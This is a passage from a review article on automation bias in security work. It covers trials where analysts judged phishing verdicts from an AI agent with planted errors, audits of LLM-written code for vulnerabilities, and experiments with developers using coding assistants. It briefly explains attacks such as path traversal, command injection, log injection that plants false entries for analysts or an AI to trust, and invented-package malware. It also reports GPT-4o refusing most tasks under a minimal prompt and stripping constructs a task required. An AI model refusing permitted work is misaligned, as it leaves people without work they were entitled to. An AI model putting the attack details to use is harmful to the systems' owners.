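The answer changes if a missed threat costs more than four times as much as a false alarm. Above a ratio of about five, the aware group's judgements are better than accepting every verdict, and above about 14, the control group's more suspicious judgements are better than both. These thresholds apply when one benign verdict in 20 is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, where about one in 90 was wrong, the second threshold would be about 65 if analysts behaved in the same way. A phishing email that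 leads to ransomware costs far more than 65 needless investigations, but one that leads to a single password reset may not. The 46% figure shows that the agent changed analysts' judgements, but whether it counts as overreliance depends on what the missed email would have done.

### Weak points in the trial

Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the result. This is less of a concern for the finding about false assurances than for the productivity figures, because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate that finding.

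The planted errors are a bigger problem because they may not resemble the errors an agent makes by itself. Bono placed them on ordinary malicious emails, which the control group caught about as often as the other malicious ones (83% against 82%). An agent's own errors probably fall on emails that are hard to classify, and people would miss more of those with or without its help. The borrowed reasons were also chosen to fit, whereas an agent that misclassifies an email may give reasons that expose the mistake. The true effect of a false assurance could therefore be larger or smaller than 29 points.

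The aware and control groups differed in the order of their emails as well as in the verdicts. In the aware group, the false assurance always came after the five flagged emails, somewhere in a run of 20 that the agent had judged benign. In the control group, it could come anywhere. An analyst who has just passed ten harmless emails in a row may expect the eleventh to be harmless too. The blind group saw emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its results could have shown how much of the effect came from the order, but the published comparison of behaviour leaves that group out.

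Bono dropped 13 responses that scored below 40%, four from the control group, three from the aware group and six from the blind group. These exclusions cannot account for the finding, although excluding people by their results is risky in a trial. If all four dropped control analysts had missed the wrongly cleared threat and all three dropped aware analysts had caught it, the gap between those groups would still be about 21 points. The rule also did not remove anyone for following the agent too closely, since an analyst who accepted every verdict would have scored 92%.

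Bono also reports that the aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email and offers this as evidence of diligence. The table of times uses inconsistent units, so this claim needs confirmation.

### Studies without planted errors

Other studies of analysts with AI are often cited as evidence that overreliance is not a problem. The best known is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It randomly assigned 148 people with experience in security operations or incident response to investigate two alerts. One alert concerned unauthorised access to a storage area on Amazon's cloud, and the other a series of failed logins to Microsoft accounts. Participants in one condition used standard tools, and those in the other also had an investigation agent from the vendor Dropzone AI.

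Analysts with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Reports of their accuracy gains differ. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) gives gains of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, which would be gains of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may describe different measures, but both show higher accuracy with the agent.

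The agent also seems to have helped people stay thorough. The completeness of their investigations fell by 29% from the first alert to the second without the agent, and by 16% with it.

Neither the Alliance's release nor its summary of the report mentions any planted wrong output. If the agent was right about both alerts, an analyst who copied its conclusions would have scored as well as one who checked every log. Virtualization Review argues that the gains came from "genuine efficiency rather than overreliance on automation", because both groups were about equally confident in their findings (3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale). Equal confidence cannot show that, because analysts can be as confident in a conclusion they copied as in one they checked.

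Dropzone supported the project as a corporate member of the Alliance, which says the company had no influence on the content. If the AI makes no mistakes, even a fully independent study can measure only the benefit of good output, not what people do with bad output.

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) comes closer to addressing the question, but on a much smaller scale. In the study, 21 master's students with security backgrounds were given six tasks modelled on a professional certification exam. Eleven worked without AI, and ten could use any LLM they liked. The two focus groups were convenience samples, so they may have differed from the start.

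The students with an LLM did better on routine tasks. The largest gap was on a harmless email, which 88% of them recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of those working alone. As in Microsoft's trial, the AI helped people avoid false alarms. On one hard question, the right answer was for organisations to share threat intelligence, but several students with an LLM chose other defences. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that fluent answers can hide a lack of understanding and lead people to accept mistakes. However, they did not plant wrong suggestions, and they do not report whether the LLM had suggested each wrong answer, so some mistakes may have been the students' own.

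Their other example of failure is less well supported. The text says students with an LLM often matched redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies) with threats it does little to stop, but the accompanying chart shows all of these students matching it with ransomware, which the text describes as a suitable choice.

The same chart shows that everyone with an LLM gave the same answer for two of the four defences in the matching task, while no more than 55% of the students working alone agreed on any answer. The shared answers may have been good. But if a whole team consults the same model, its members are likely to make the same mistakes, and a colleague's second opinion becomes less useful as a check.

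### First impressions and fluent reasons

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants, not all of them professional analysts, triage a sequence of alerts with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People who began with a run of correct advice moved towards accepting the AI's advice almost automatically, deciding faster and disagreeing less as the session went on. Those who saw an error early kept checking and overriding the AI even after it had improved. Confident wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation, including some who had been sceptical.

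The first part fits the life-support experiment, in which an early failure made students more careful. But the evidence is thin. The description of participants doesn't say how many there were, and the results report trends without effect sizes. Malamas and Koutras also state that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour, so it is hard to see how only some of them could have seen early errors.

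Two further experiments examined whether an AI's reasons help analysts judge its verdicts, with conflicting results. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students classify simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with only a bar showing the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, and 82% with a confidence bar plus an optional rationale. People read the written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Each person judged only four alerts in each style. Nobody worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether any of the styles helped people do better than they would have alone.

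In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) asked 139 people with security knowledge to decide whether to block suspicious web domains. Explanations lowered their trust in the AI without improving their performance. Participants seem to have compared the AI's criteria with their own and found them different. Rajhans's larger effects may reflect the style of explanation or the small sample in that study.

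### Analysts at work

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), analysed a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire, in which 45 analysts in working security operations centres asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. That is about seven questions per analyst per month. Most were about routine, low-risk work such as interpreting technical data, editing text and analysing malware code. Analysts who use an AI this way have fewer chances to accept a wrong verdict, though the AI can still lead them to one by misreading malware code.

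Measuring acceptance of wrong output is much harder in live work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied tickets that analysts handled with an AI companion introduced into their security operations centre. The researchers could not use the analysts' decisions to judge the AI's accuracy, because its reasoning had influenced those decisions. If analyst and AI agree that an alert is harmless, the ticket records a success whether or not an intruder got in. The researchers suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. The choice of alerts would still be a problem, since the original analysts decided which ones to bring to the companion.

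### What practitioners say about overreliance

Unlike the evidence so far, which concerns what people did, interviews and surveys record what they believe and prefer. Practitioners are clearly worried. Thurner and colleagues asked 25 interviewees from 17 organisations to rate five risks of using LLMs in a security operations centre: overreliance, hallucination (an LLM making things up), bias, leaks of sensitive data, and performance that degrades over time. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews.

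The researchers had supplied the list, which may have made each risk seem more pressing. The ranking is still informative, because the interviewees could have blamed the model but mostly blamed people. One manager described how the habit forms after a period of good results: "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" This resembles the self-sustaining habit that Manzey and colleagues proposed.

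Most interviewees said that a person verifies the AI's output before it takes effect, but a few admitted that they did not always check it. Thurner and colleagues warn that interviewees may have overstated how thoroughly they check, so the number who sometimes skip the check is probably higher.

The interviewees named several causes of overreliance, and the experiments support some better than others. The monitoring experiments support time pressure well, because people missed failures only when they had other tasks. Interviewees also thought analysts feel less accountable when an AI shares the decision, which is consistent with the finding that flight students who "off-loaded" responsibility made more errors.

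The evidence on inexperience is mixed. Rajhans found novices more inclined to accept fluent rationales. But in Microsoft's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience had recall eight to nine points higher than the rest. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. Familiarity with the task may matter more than years in the job.

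Most interviewees wanted LLMs to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Microsoft's trial offers some support for this, since analysts seemed to reject false alarms more often than false assurances. But they still accepted more than half the false alarms, and a tool that raises many more of them would bring back the overload that led teams to adopt AI.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about how much automation they wanted at two stages of responding to an incident. The analysts preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little desire for anything in between. These preferences don't show how well analysts perform under either arrangement, but they suggest that many would dislike confirming an AI's recommendations and may therefore do it carelessly.

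Analysts currently appear to use LLMs mostly to support their own decisions. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit between December 2022 and September 2025. The posters, whose jobs the researchers could not verify, mostly described using LLMs this way and rarely gave them full control. Many said LLMs saved them time, but also complained that the output was unreliable and that checking it took up part of the time saved.

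## How often is AI-written code insecure?

How often AI-written code is wrong partly determines whether an engineer who runs an AI-written script without reading it is relying on the AI too much. This frequency is *p* in the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when *pdL* > *c*. Researchers estimate it through audits, in which they collect many programs written by models and count how many contain a security flaw.

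### How an audit works

Most audits begin with prompts for tasks that a programmer can complete safely or unsafely, and the prompts don't mention the danger. One prompt in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes a web page that takes a file name from the address bar and returns that file from a folder of images.

The researchers then have one or more models write the code. Google's Gemini responded to this prompt with a page that opens any file the visitor names. A visitor who asks for *../../etc/passwd* can fetch the server's list of user accounts, which is outside the image folder. This attack is known as path traversal. IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks access to files outside the folder.

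Next comes the search for flaws, for which researchers have four main methods:

- *Static analysis* matches the code against known dangerous patterns or traces where a visitor's input goes. It can handle thousands of programs, but it misses some flaws and flags some harmless code.
- *Manual review* can catch flaws that depend on what the program is for, but it is slow.
- *Formal proof* turns part of the program into a logical formula, and a solver searches for an input that triggers the fault.
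- *A working exploit* attacks the running program. Success settles the matter, but failure is weak evidence of safety. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, points out that an attack may simply never have reached the flaw.

Finally the researchers count, and usually report the share of programs with at least one flaw.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) describes the best-known early audit, from 2022. Pearce and colleagues gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios based on the most dangerous entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. People still quote that figure, but it comes from a model several generations old, tested on tasks chosen to be risky.

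### Results for newer models

Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, has given the same 80 tasks to more than 100 models. According to its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), each task is a short function with a comment in place of the missing code, saying what that code should do, such as fetching a user's record from a database. The model fills the gap without security advice, and Veracode's static analyser checks whether it took the unsafe option. The tasks cover four types of flaw in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination.

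In the 2025 report, models used the safe option in 55% of tasks. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), released in July, puts the average at 56%, although almost all the code now compiles. Of the 11 models in the new round, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others.

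These figures are approximate. The same release gives averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones. An overall average can't be higher than both, so the 56% must cover a different set of models. Small differences between models also mean little, because with only 80 tasks, chance alone can move a score by five points. For example, GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in October 2025, only four points above the best model of 2026.

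Surikov (2026) found similar results for Anthropic's models in *Securing AI-Generated Code*. He had four Claude models answer 26 risky Python prompts many times and scanned the answers with two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. The scans found nothing in 54% of first drafts from Opus 4.8, 47% from Sonnet 4.6, 35% from Sonnet 5 and 31% from Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

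In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each, across five categories of security-critical work, and found a flaw in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. A solver formally proved 1,055 of the findings, and only pattern matching supported the rest. Flaw rates ranged from 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62% for GPT-4o. They did not test flagship models, leaving those for later work.

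None of these audits covers the flagship models released in autumn 2026. They suggest that when nobody asks for security, mid-2026 models introduce a flaw in roughly one third to two thirds of tasks prone to security flaws.

### Code from real use

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code from real ChatGPT conversations rather than tasks designed to invite flaws. It covered 82,843 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and it reports a separate rate for each type of flaw. Of the C and C++ programs, 14.85% called a function that can easily write past the end of its memory. About 29% of regular expressions (patterns for searching text) were open to an attack in which a crafted input makes the search run almost without end. Only about 0.5% of the relevant code used weak random numbers in security-sensitive places.

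The 14.85% could be too high, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues' rules flag the risky functions even where the program uses them safely, or too low, because the rules miss memory errors that arise in other ways.

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined 7,703 GitHub files whose comments credit an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. CodeQL reported at least one finding in 46.4% of the files it analysed. Because CodeQL also reports ordinary bugs, the share of files with security weaknesses is lower. Surikov cites a figure of 12.1% for files with a recognised weakness, with the highest rates in Python. These files may be better than typical AI code, because people had reviewed them, perhaps corrected them, and chosen to publish them. Even so, Andročec summarises an audit by Fu and colleagues that found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets that Copilot had contributed to GitHub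 projects.

### Why the rates range from a tenth to three quarters

*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest overall rates. Static analysis flagged between 65% and 76% of the programs written for 424 Python tasks, which came from a collection of vulnerability-prone problems. Some of these problems explicitly ask for an unsafe construct.

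| Audit | Code examined | What counted as a flaw | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* | Files on GitHub that credit an AI, in several languages | A recognised weakness found by CodeQL | 12% |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | C and C++ from ChatGPT conversations | A call to a risky function | 15% |
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot programs for 89 risky scenarios | A known weakness pattern | About 40% |
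| Veracode | Gaps in 80 functions, more than 100 models | The one flaw each task invites | 44% |
| Surikov | 26 risky Python tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 | Any finding by CodeQL or Bandit | 46% |
| Blain and Noiseux | 500 security-critical tasks, seven models | A pattern match or proof by their own tool | 56% |
| Urmi and colleagues | 424 vulnerability-prone Python tasks, two models | Any finding by CodeQL or Bandit | 65–76% |

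Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models passed 87% of the tasks on encryption and 83% of those on SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting (letting an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser) and 12% on log injection (letting an attacker write false entries into a log). Veracode would have reported flaws in about 15% of programs if it had tested only the first two categories, and in more than 85% if it had tested only the last two. Flaw rates in Blain and Noiseux's categories vary almost as much, from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

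The choice of detector can affect the measured rate even more. Blain and Noiseux compared tools on the same 250 programs. Two common analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6% of them. Cobalt, a tool made by Blain and Noiseux's own company, flagged 64.8% and produced a proof for 36% (90 programs). CodeQL was run on those 90 and flagged none.

The 64.8% rate may include flaws that cannot occur in practice, so the other tools did not necessarily miss that many real vulnerabilities. Many of the proofs concern C programs that reserve memory for *n* numbers of four bytes each. If the computer multiplies in 32 bits and *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the product wraps round to four bytes, and the program then writes far past the memory it reserved. The solver gives that value of *n* as proof that the line is unsafe, but its formula assumes 32-bit arithmetic and lets *n* take any value. On a 64-bit machine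 this particular product would not wrap, and in many programs no attacker can choose *n*. Blain and Noiseux triggered six of seven selected flaws in test programs, but because the seven were hand-picked, the result is weak evidence about the other findings.

The common tools have gaps. Morkonda and colleagues looked for 12 weaknesses, and CodeQL found no instances of six of them, partly because it had no queries for three. They asked GPT-4o to look instead. Urmi and colleagues read some of the programs that both their analysers had passed and found code that let users run their own database commands.

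The rate also depends on what is counted. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o refused or returned no code for 338 of Urmi and colleagues' 424 tasks. Bandit flagged 59 of the 86 programs GPT-4o did write, which is 69% of the programs but 14% of the tasks. A better-structured prompt ended most of the refusals, so the flagged share of tasks rose to 68%, although the programs were only slightly worse. The size of the unit matters too. Andročec's scanners reported at least three findings in each of 400 complete web applications, so by the usual measure the rate would be 100%.

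### Is human code any better?

Few of these audits compare the AI's code with human code on the same tasks, and without that comparison a high rate of insecure code doesn't show that AI code is worse. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models omit overflow checks because C code on the internet overwhelmingly omits them. If so, human programmers also leave the checks out and might have done just as badly on the same prompts. Veracode's results for log injection raise the same doubt, because a single function often doesn't show whether a value came from an attacker or has already been cleaned elsewhere, and a human given only that function would have the same difficulty.

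Chong and colleagues, as summarised by Livshits, compared C code written by GPT-4o with C code written by people. Static analysis found 11.2% more security issues in the model's solutions to programming puzzles and 7.1% more in its implementations of standard algorithms. Morkonda and colleagues cite a comparison by Asare and colleagues in which models did about as well as human developers, with some variation between types of flaw. On this evidence, AI code is about as secure as human code or slightly less so. Neither comparison tested the models of 2026 or looked at code by security engineers, who might avoid these flaws more often than other programmers or, if they rarely write software, less often.

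Even if AI-written code has flaws at the same rate as human-written code, using AI could still lead to more flaws in total, because a team that can produce a script in two minutes will probably produce more scripts. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of all new code in organisations that have adopted it.

Comparing AI-written code with human-written code helps a team decide who should write it, but the team needs the flaw rate to decide whether anyone should read it before use. Suppose reading a script takes an hour and always exposes any flaw. If 12% of scripts are flawed, reading is worthwhile whenever a flaw would cause more than about eight hours of work. If 56% are flawed, the threshold is under two hours. Real readers miss some flaws, which raises both thresholds, and experiments with developers show by how much.

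### Does asking for secure code help?

Adding a sentence about security to the prompt, the easiest remedy, made little difference when Blain and Noiseux tested it on five models. They told the models to follow security best practice and guard against integer overflow. The share of flawed programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a change they call noise, and the memory errors hardly changed.

Urmi and colleagues tested several prompt wordings, including references to published security standards and a warning that hostile users might attack the code. For GPT-4o, the share of programs with a flaw fell from 76% with the plain structured prompt to 72% with the warning. For a small Llama model, it fell from 75% to 65%. The share of GPT-4o findings that were high-severity also fell, from 20.8% to 13.6%. The plain prompt already told the model to choose "safety and clarity over brevity" when uncertain,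 so the comparison may understate the effect of a security instruction.

The security warnings also made GPT-4o more likely to replace or remove unsafe constructs that a task explicitly required. In a sample of 15 tasks, it did so in three under the plain prompt and in nine or ten under the security prompts. That is an improvement for most software, but a security team that needs a deliberately unsafe program to test its defences would get one without the flaw the test depends on.

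Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested different additions to 1,126 real prompts on five newer models. Telling the model to act as a security researcher did not reliably help. Giving it a static analyser's findings on earlier code worked best for most models, though the overall effect was small. Their score is the average severity of the flaws found, so it can fall even when the number of flaws does not.

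Andročec's experiment used the most recent models and had the most encouraging result. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each built 100 small web applications twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. The paragraph named specific measures, such as strong password hashing, secure cookies and protection against SQL injection. It cut the average number of scanner findings by about a third, from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14. High-severity findings in the code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54.

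The same paragraph doubled the number of outside packages the applications relied on, from about three to more than six. Serious published warnings about those packages and the packages they depend on rose from 198 to 344. Some of the added packages served no purpose. Of 38 comparable applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 had a package for logins or sessions with the paragraph, compared with 17 without it. All the warnings specific to the secured versions came through three packages, and the 12 applications that used only alternatives to them had no serious warnings. Naming safe packages in the prompt might therefore help, although Andročec noticed the pattern afterwards and did not test the idea.

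The web applications may have improved more than the single programs because of what the scanners looked for. Most of the reduction came from correcting default settings, such as missing security headers, which an agent can fix once for the whole application when the prompt lists them. Changing an existing program securely is harder. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from real projects, where only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure and hints about the weakness didn't solve the problem.

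Very specific advice to the model can reduce flaws much more. Surikov reports that Kharma and colleagues cut flaws by 94.5% on a standard set of test prompts with a method that includes telling the model how to avoid the weakness each task is likely to produce. But an engineer has to know which weakness to expect before giving such advice, and is then already well placed to check the code.

Most scripts also change after the first draft. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that experts and analysers had found free of flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, and nobody corrected the code in between. The number of critical flaws rose by 37.6% over five rounds. Requests for new features introduced 158 flaws, requests for speed 124, vague requests to "improve"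 the code 67, and requests for better security 38. In one case, a request for speed led the model to remove a memory check in the first round.

Revisions that asked for security were by far the safest kind, but they still introduced 38 flaws in 100 revisions of code that had none at the start. The experiment used ten programs and one model from 2024, so newer models may do better. The procedure resembles how a response script grows when an engineer asks a model every few weeks to support one more product and tests only whether the new part works.

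### Code written for defence

No published audit appears to have tested AI-written log parsers, scanners or response scripts as a group. The closest study, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), covers 675 security-related changes that AI agents proposed to software projects. Semgrep found that 104 of them (15.4%) introduced at least one issue, most often an inefficient regular expression. The sample may include few tools that a security operations centre would run, because it would also count work on the security of ordinary applications. Semgrep was also one of the two analysers that found so little in Blain and Noiseux's programs.

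The findings of the general audits apply to some defensive code more than others, because a flaw's importance depends on who controls the input and what the program is allowed to do.

A log parser reads text that attackers can partly control, since anyone can type anything into a login form. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that a slow regular expression can do harm only if it receives hostile input. A log parser will receive such input, so an intruder could submit a user name that keeps the parser busy while the real attack goes unrecorded. Log injection, where models did worst in Veracode's tests, is also more serious in defensive tools. If a script writes user names into a log without removing line breaks, an attacker can add a line saying that an administrator approved the login, and an analyst or an AI may later treat that line as evidence.

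Response scripts often run with administrator rights. If a script pastes a computer's name from an alert into the system command that isolates the machine, an attacker who can choose that name can add a command of their own, and the script will run it. This flaw, command injection, made up between 39% and 50% of the findings in Urmi and colleagues' programs, though their tasks were chosen to make such flaws likely. Another risk is invented packages, which made up 14% of the distinct Python packages that Khanmohammadi and colleagues found in ChatGPT's code. An attacker can publish malware under an invented name and wait for someone to install it.

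Other audit results matter less for defensive tools. Cross-site scripting is irrelevant to a script with no web page. A scanner may flag the old hash function MD5 as weak cryptography, but using it only to look up a known malware sample is safe. A script that runs once on trusted files and is then deleted gives an attacker little opportunity.

The largest gap in these audits is that they mostly check whether an attacker could exploit the code, while defensive code can also fail by not doing its job. Veracode doesn't test whether the code works, apart from checking that it compiles and reading a small sample by hand. A log parser that silently skips every line it can't read may contain no weakness from the CWE catalogue, and a static analyser would probably pass it. An analyst searching the parser's output for an intruder would find nothing and could take that as a sign that nobody broke in.

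## Do developers with an AI assistant notice the flaws?

Most of the audits in the previous section counted flaws in code that nobody had edited. A developer using an AI assistant can change, test or reject its suggestions, so some flaws should never reach the finished program. To find out how many flaws remain, researchers compare developers with and without an assistant.

These experiments measure the flaws in the finished code, the developers' confidence in it and, less often, how they checked it. A flaw is better evidence of automation bias if developers avoid it when they work alone but leave it in when an assistant suggests it. Flaws alone can't establish automation bias, because the tool may just have been poor and the user unable to judge its output.

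### Three early experiments that disagreed

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly undergraduates, short security-related tasks (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). On four of the five tasks in the analysis, people with an AI assistant produced secure solutions less often than people without one. When asked to encrypt a message, 21% of those with the assistant produced a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without. On a task that involved adding a record to a database, 36% of those with the assistant left the code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others.

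In their abstract, Perry and colleagues call the assisted code "significantly less secure", which is a little too strong. When they pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the effect of the assistant just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no single task met the stricter threshold they had set because they were running several tests. Only 14 people worked without AI, so each person's result shifts that group's percentages by about seven points.

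In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write a shopping-list program, half of them with an assistant. The researchers tested whether they could rule out an increase in critical bugs of more than 10%, a margin they chose in advance. They ruled this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). Later papers sometimes wrongly describe the result as an increase of up to 10%. The assisted students had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line of code but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09).

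Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 participants solve one problem with GitHub Copilot and another without it. A score of 100 meant a solution had none of the weaknesses they looked for. On the easier problem, the median score was 82 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

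| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 with AI, 14 without | 29 with AI, 29 without | 25, each working both ways |
| Assistant | A large version of OpenAI's Codex | A smaller version of Codex | GitHub Copilot |
| Tasks | Five short ones in Python, JavaScript and C | Eleven functions of one program in C | A sign-in function and a transaction processor in C |
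| Time allowed | Two hours in all | Two weeks | One hour per problem |
| Measure of security | Share of solutions without a security mistake | Severe flaws per line | Share of possible weaknesses avoided |

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on choosing a safe library or method, which unaided participants could look up online. In a task about restricting access to a folder, the participants who succeeded either already knew the technique or found it by searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that those with an assistant searched less. Flaws in C more often come from forgetting to check a pointer or the length of a string, and programmers also forget these checks when they work without an assistant. Perry and colleagues' only C task showed no clear harm from the assistant, which agrees with Sandoval and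 colleagues' result.

Model strength is a less convincing explanation, because the experiment with the worst results for AI used the more powerful version of Codex. In samples this small, chance could also account for much of the difference. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) describes the results of such experiments as fragmented, with findings that vary significantly by study design.

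### A larger experiment with Gemini

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited freelance developers to build part of a web application where users log in and manage a list of links. The final sample had 159 people, 53 in each of three groups: no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, and the paid version. Everyone was instructed to pay attention to security. Two researchers then checked each program for five vulnerabilities and gave a point for each one the developer avoided.

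| Share of working programs with the vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website can act in the user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Gemini may still have made a difference. Jost and colleagues chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a "medium" effect, where the group averages vary a quarter as much as individuals within a group do (Cohen's *f* = 0.25). Here, that corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.6 points between the best and worst of three evenly spaced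 groups. If the true gap was the observed 0.45 points, an experiment like this one would miss it more than half the time, partly because only 138 of the 159 programs worked well enough to include.

A rough calculation from the published averages gives an effect of between zero and 0.9 points for the paid version and between −0.2 and 0.7 for the free version. This is fairly good evidence against the large harm that Perry and colleagues' results suggested, at least for this kind of task, but a useful benefit remains possible. However, Jost and colleagues removed 30 people who had used the wrong tools for their group, so the groups they compared were not quite the ones they had assigned.

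Programming experience did have a significant effect. About five more years (one standard deviation) raised the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 23% according to the results table, or by 43% according to the text. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace experience. But in the same table, the paid version raised the odds by 54% compared with no AI, more than the five years did. Both estimates are imprecise, and the experiment doesn't show whether experience or the paid version matters more.

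Almost all participants left the application open to cross-site request forgery, whether or not they used Gemini. Only four reported taking any measure against it. By the test above, this is not a sign of automation bias, because developers without an AI did just as badly. The participants apparently didn't know about the problem, and using Gemini didn't make up for that.

### Professionals and security interfaces

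Much security code consists of calls to ready-made functions that encrypt a connection or manage a login, and a developer can easily call them in an unsafe way. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional Java developers on two tasks that use such functions. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The developers knew the researchers would assess their code for both function and security.

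One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, which a security team's scripts do whenever they fetch logs or send a command to a firewall. Every developer's code worked, and the average time was 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. The other task used OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Of the 22 developers with Copilot, 20 produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without it.

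No solution that Mousavi and colleagues checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For the encrypted connection, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it allowed an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. Two developers without Copilot and one with it accepted any certificate a server presented, so an attacker could impersonate the server. Nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach. In the OAuth task, every solution lacked the same three protections.

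Copilot therefore made code work more often without making it significantly more secure. But if everyone makes the same mistakes with and without the AI, an experiment can't show whether the AI makes those mistakes more likely. The result also understates the risk of insecure code going into use. Without Copilot, 12 of the 22 OAuth programs didn't fully work and probably wouldn't have been used as they were. With Copilot, nearly all of them worked despite their security flaws.

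### Misplaced confidence

After each task, the developers rated whether they had solved it securely. With Copilot, they acknowledged that their solution was insecure in three of 44 ratings (one for the encrypted connection and two for OAuth). Without Copilot, they did so in eight of 44 (three and five). Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings. The percentages in their chart show that developers agreed their solution was secure in 31 of 44 ratings in each condition.

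That result complicates the best-known finding in this field, which comes from an experiment by Perry and colleagues. Participants with an assistant rated their answers as more secure than unaided participants did on every task, although their answers were often less secure. Among people who had written insecure encryption code, those with the assistant gave their answers an average security rating of 3.5 and those without it gave 2.0, but the unaided average comes from only about two people.

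In two other experiments, people with AI were somewhat more confident, but their confidence may have been justified. Jost and colleagues' participants rated the security of their code at 5.2 out of 7 without AI and 5.4 to 5.5 with Gemini, and the Gemini groups also scored slightly higher. On the harder of Asare and colleagues' problems, developers without Copilot were less confident, and their solutions had more weaknesses.

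Developers clearly overestimate the security of their code. Jost and colleagues' participants avoided about two of the five vulnerabilities on average but still rated themselves above five out of seven. The evidence that AI makes the overestimate worse is much weaker and comes mainly from one experiment with a 2022 model. Overconfidence also differs from automation bias, since a person can be overconfident about code written without any aid. It may still lead to overreliance, because a developer who believes the code is secure has little reason to check it.

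### What developers do with suggestions

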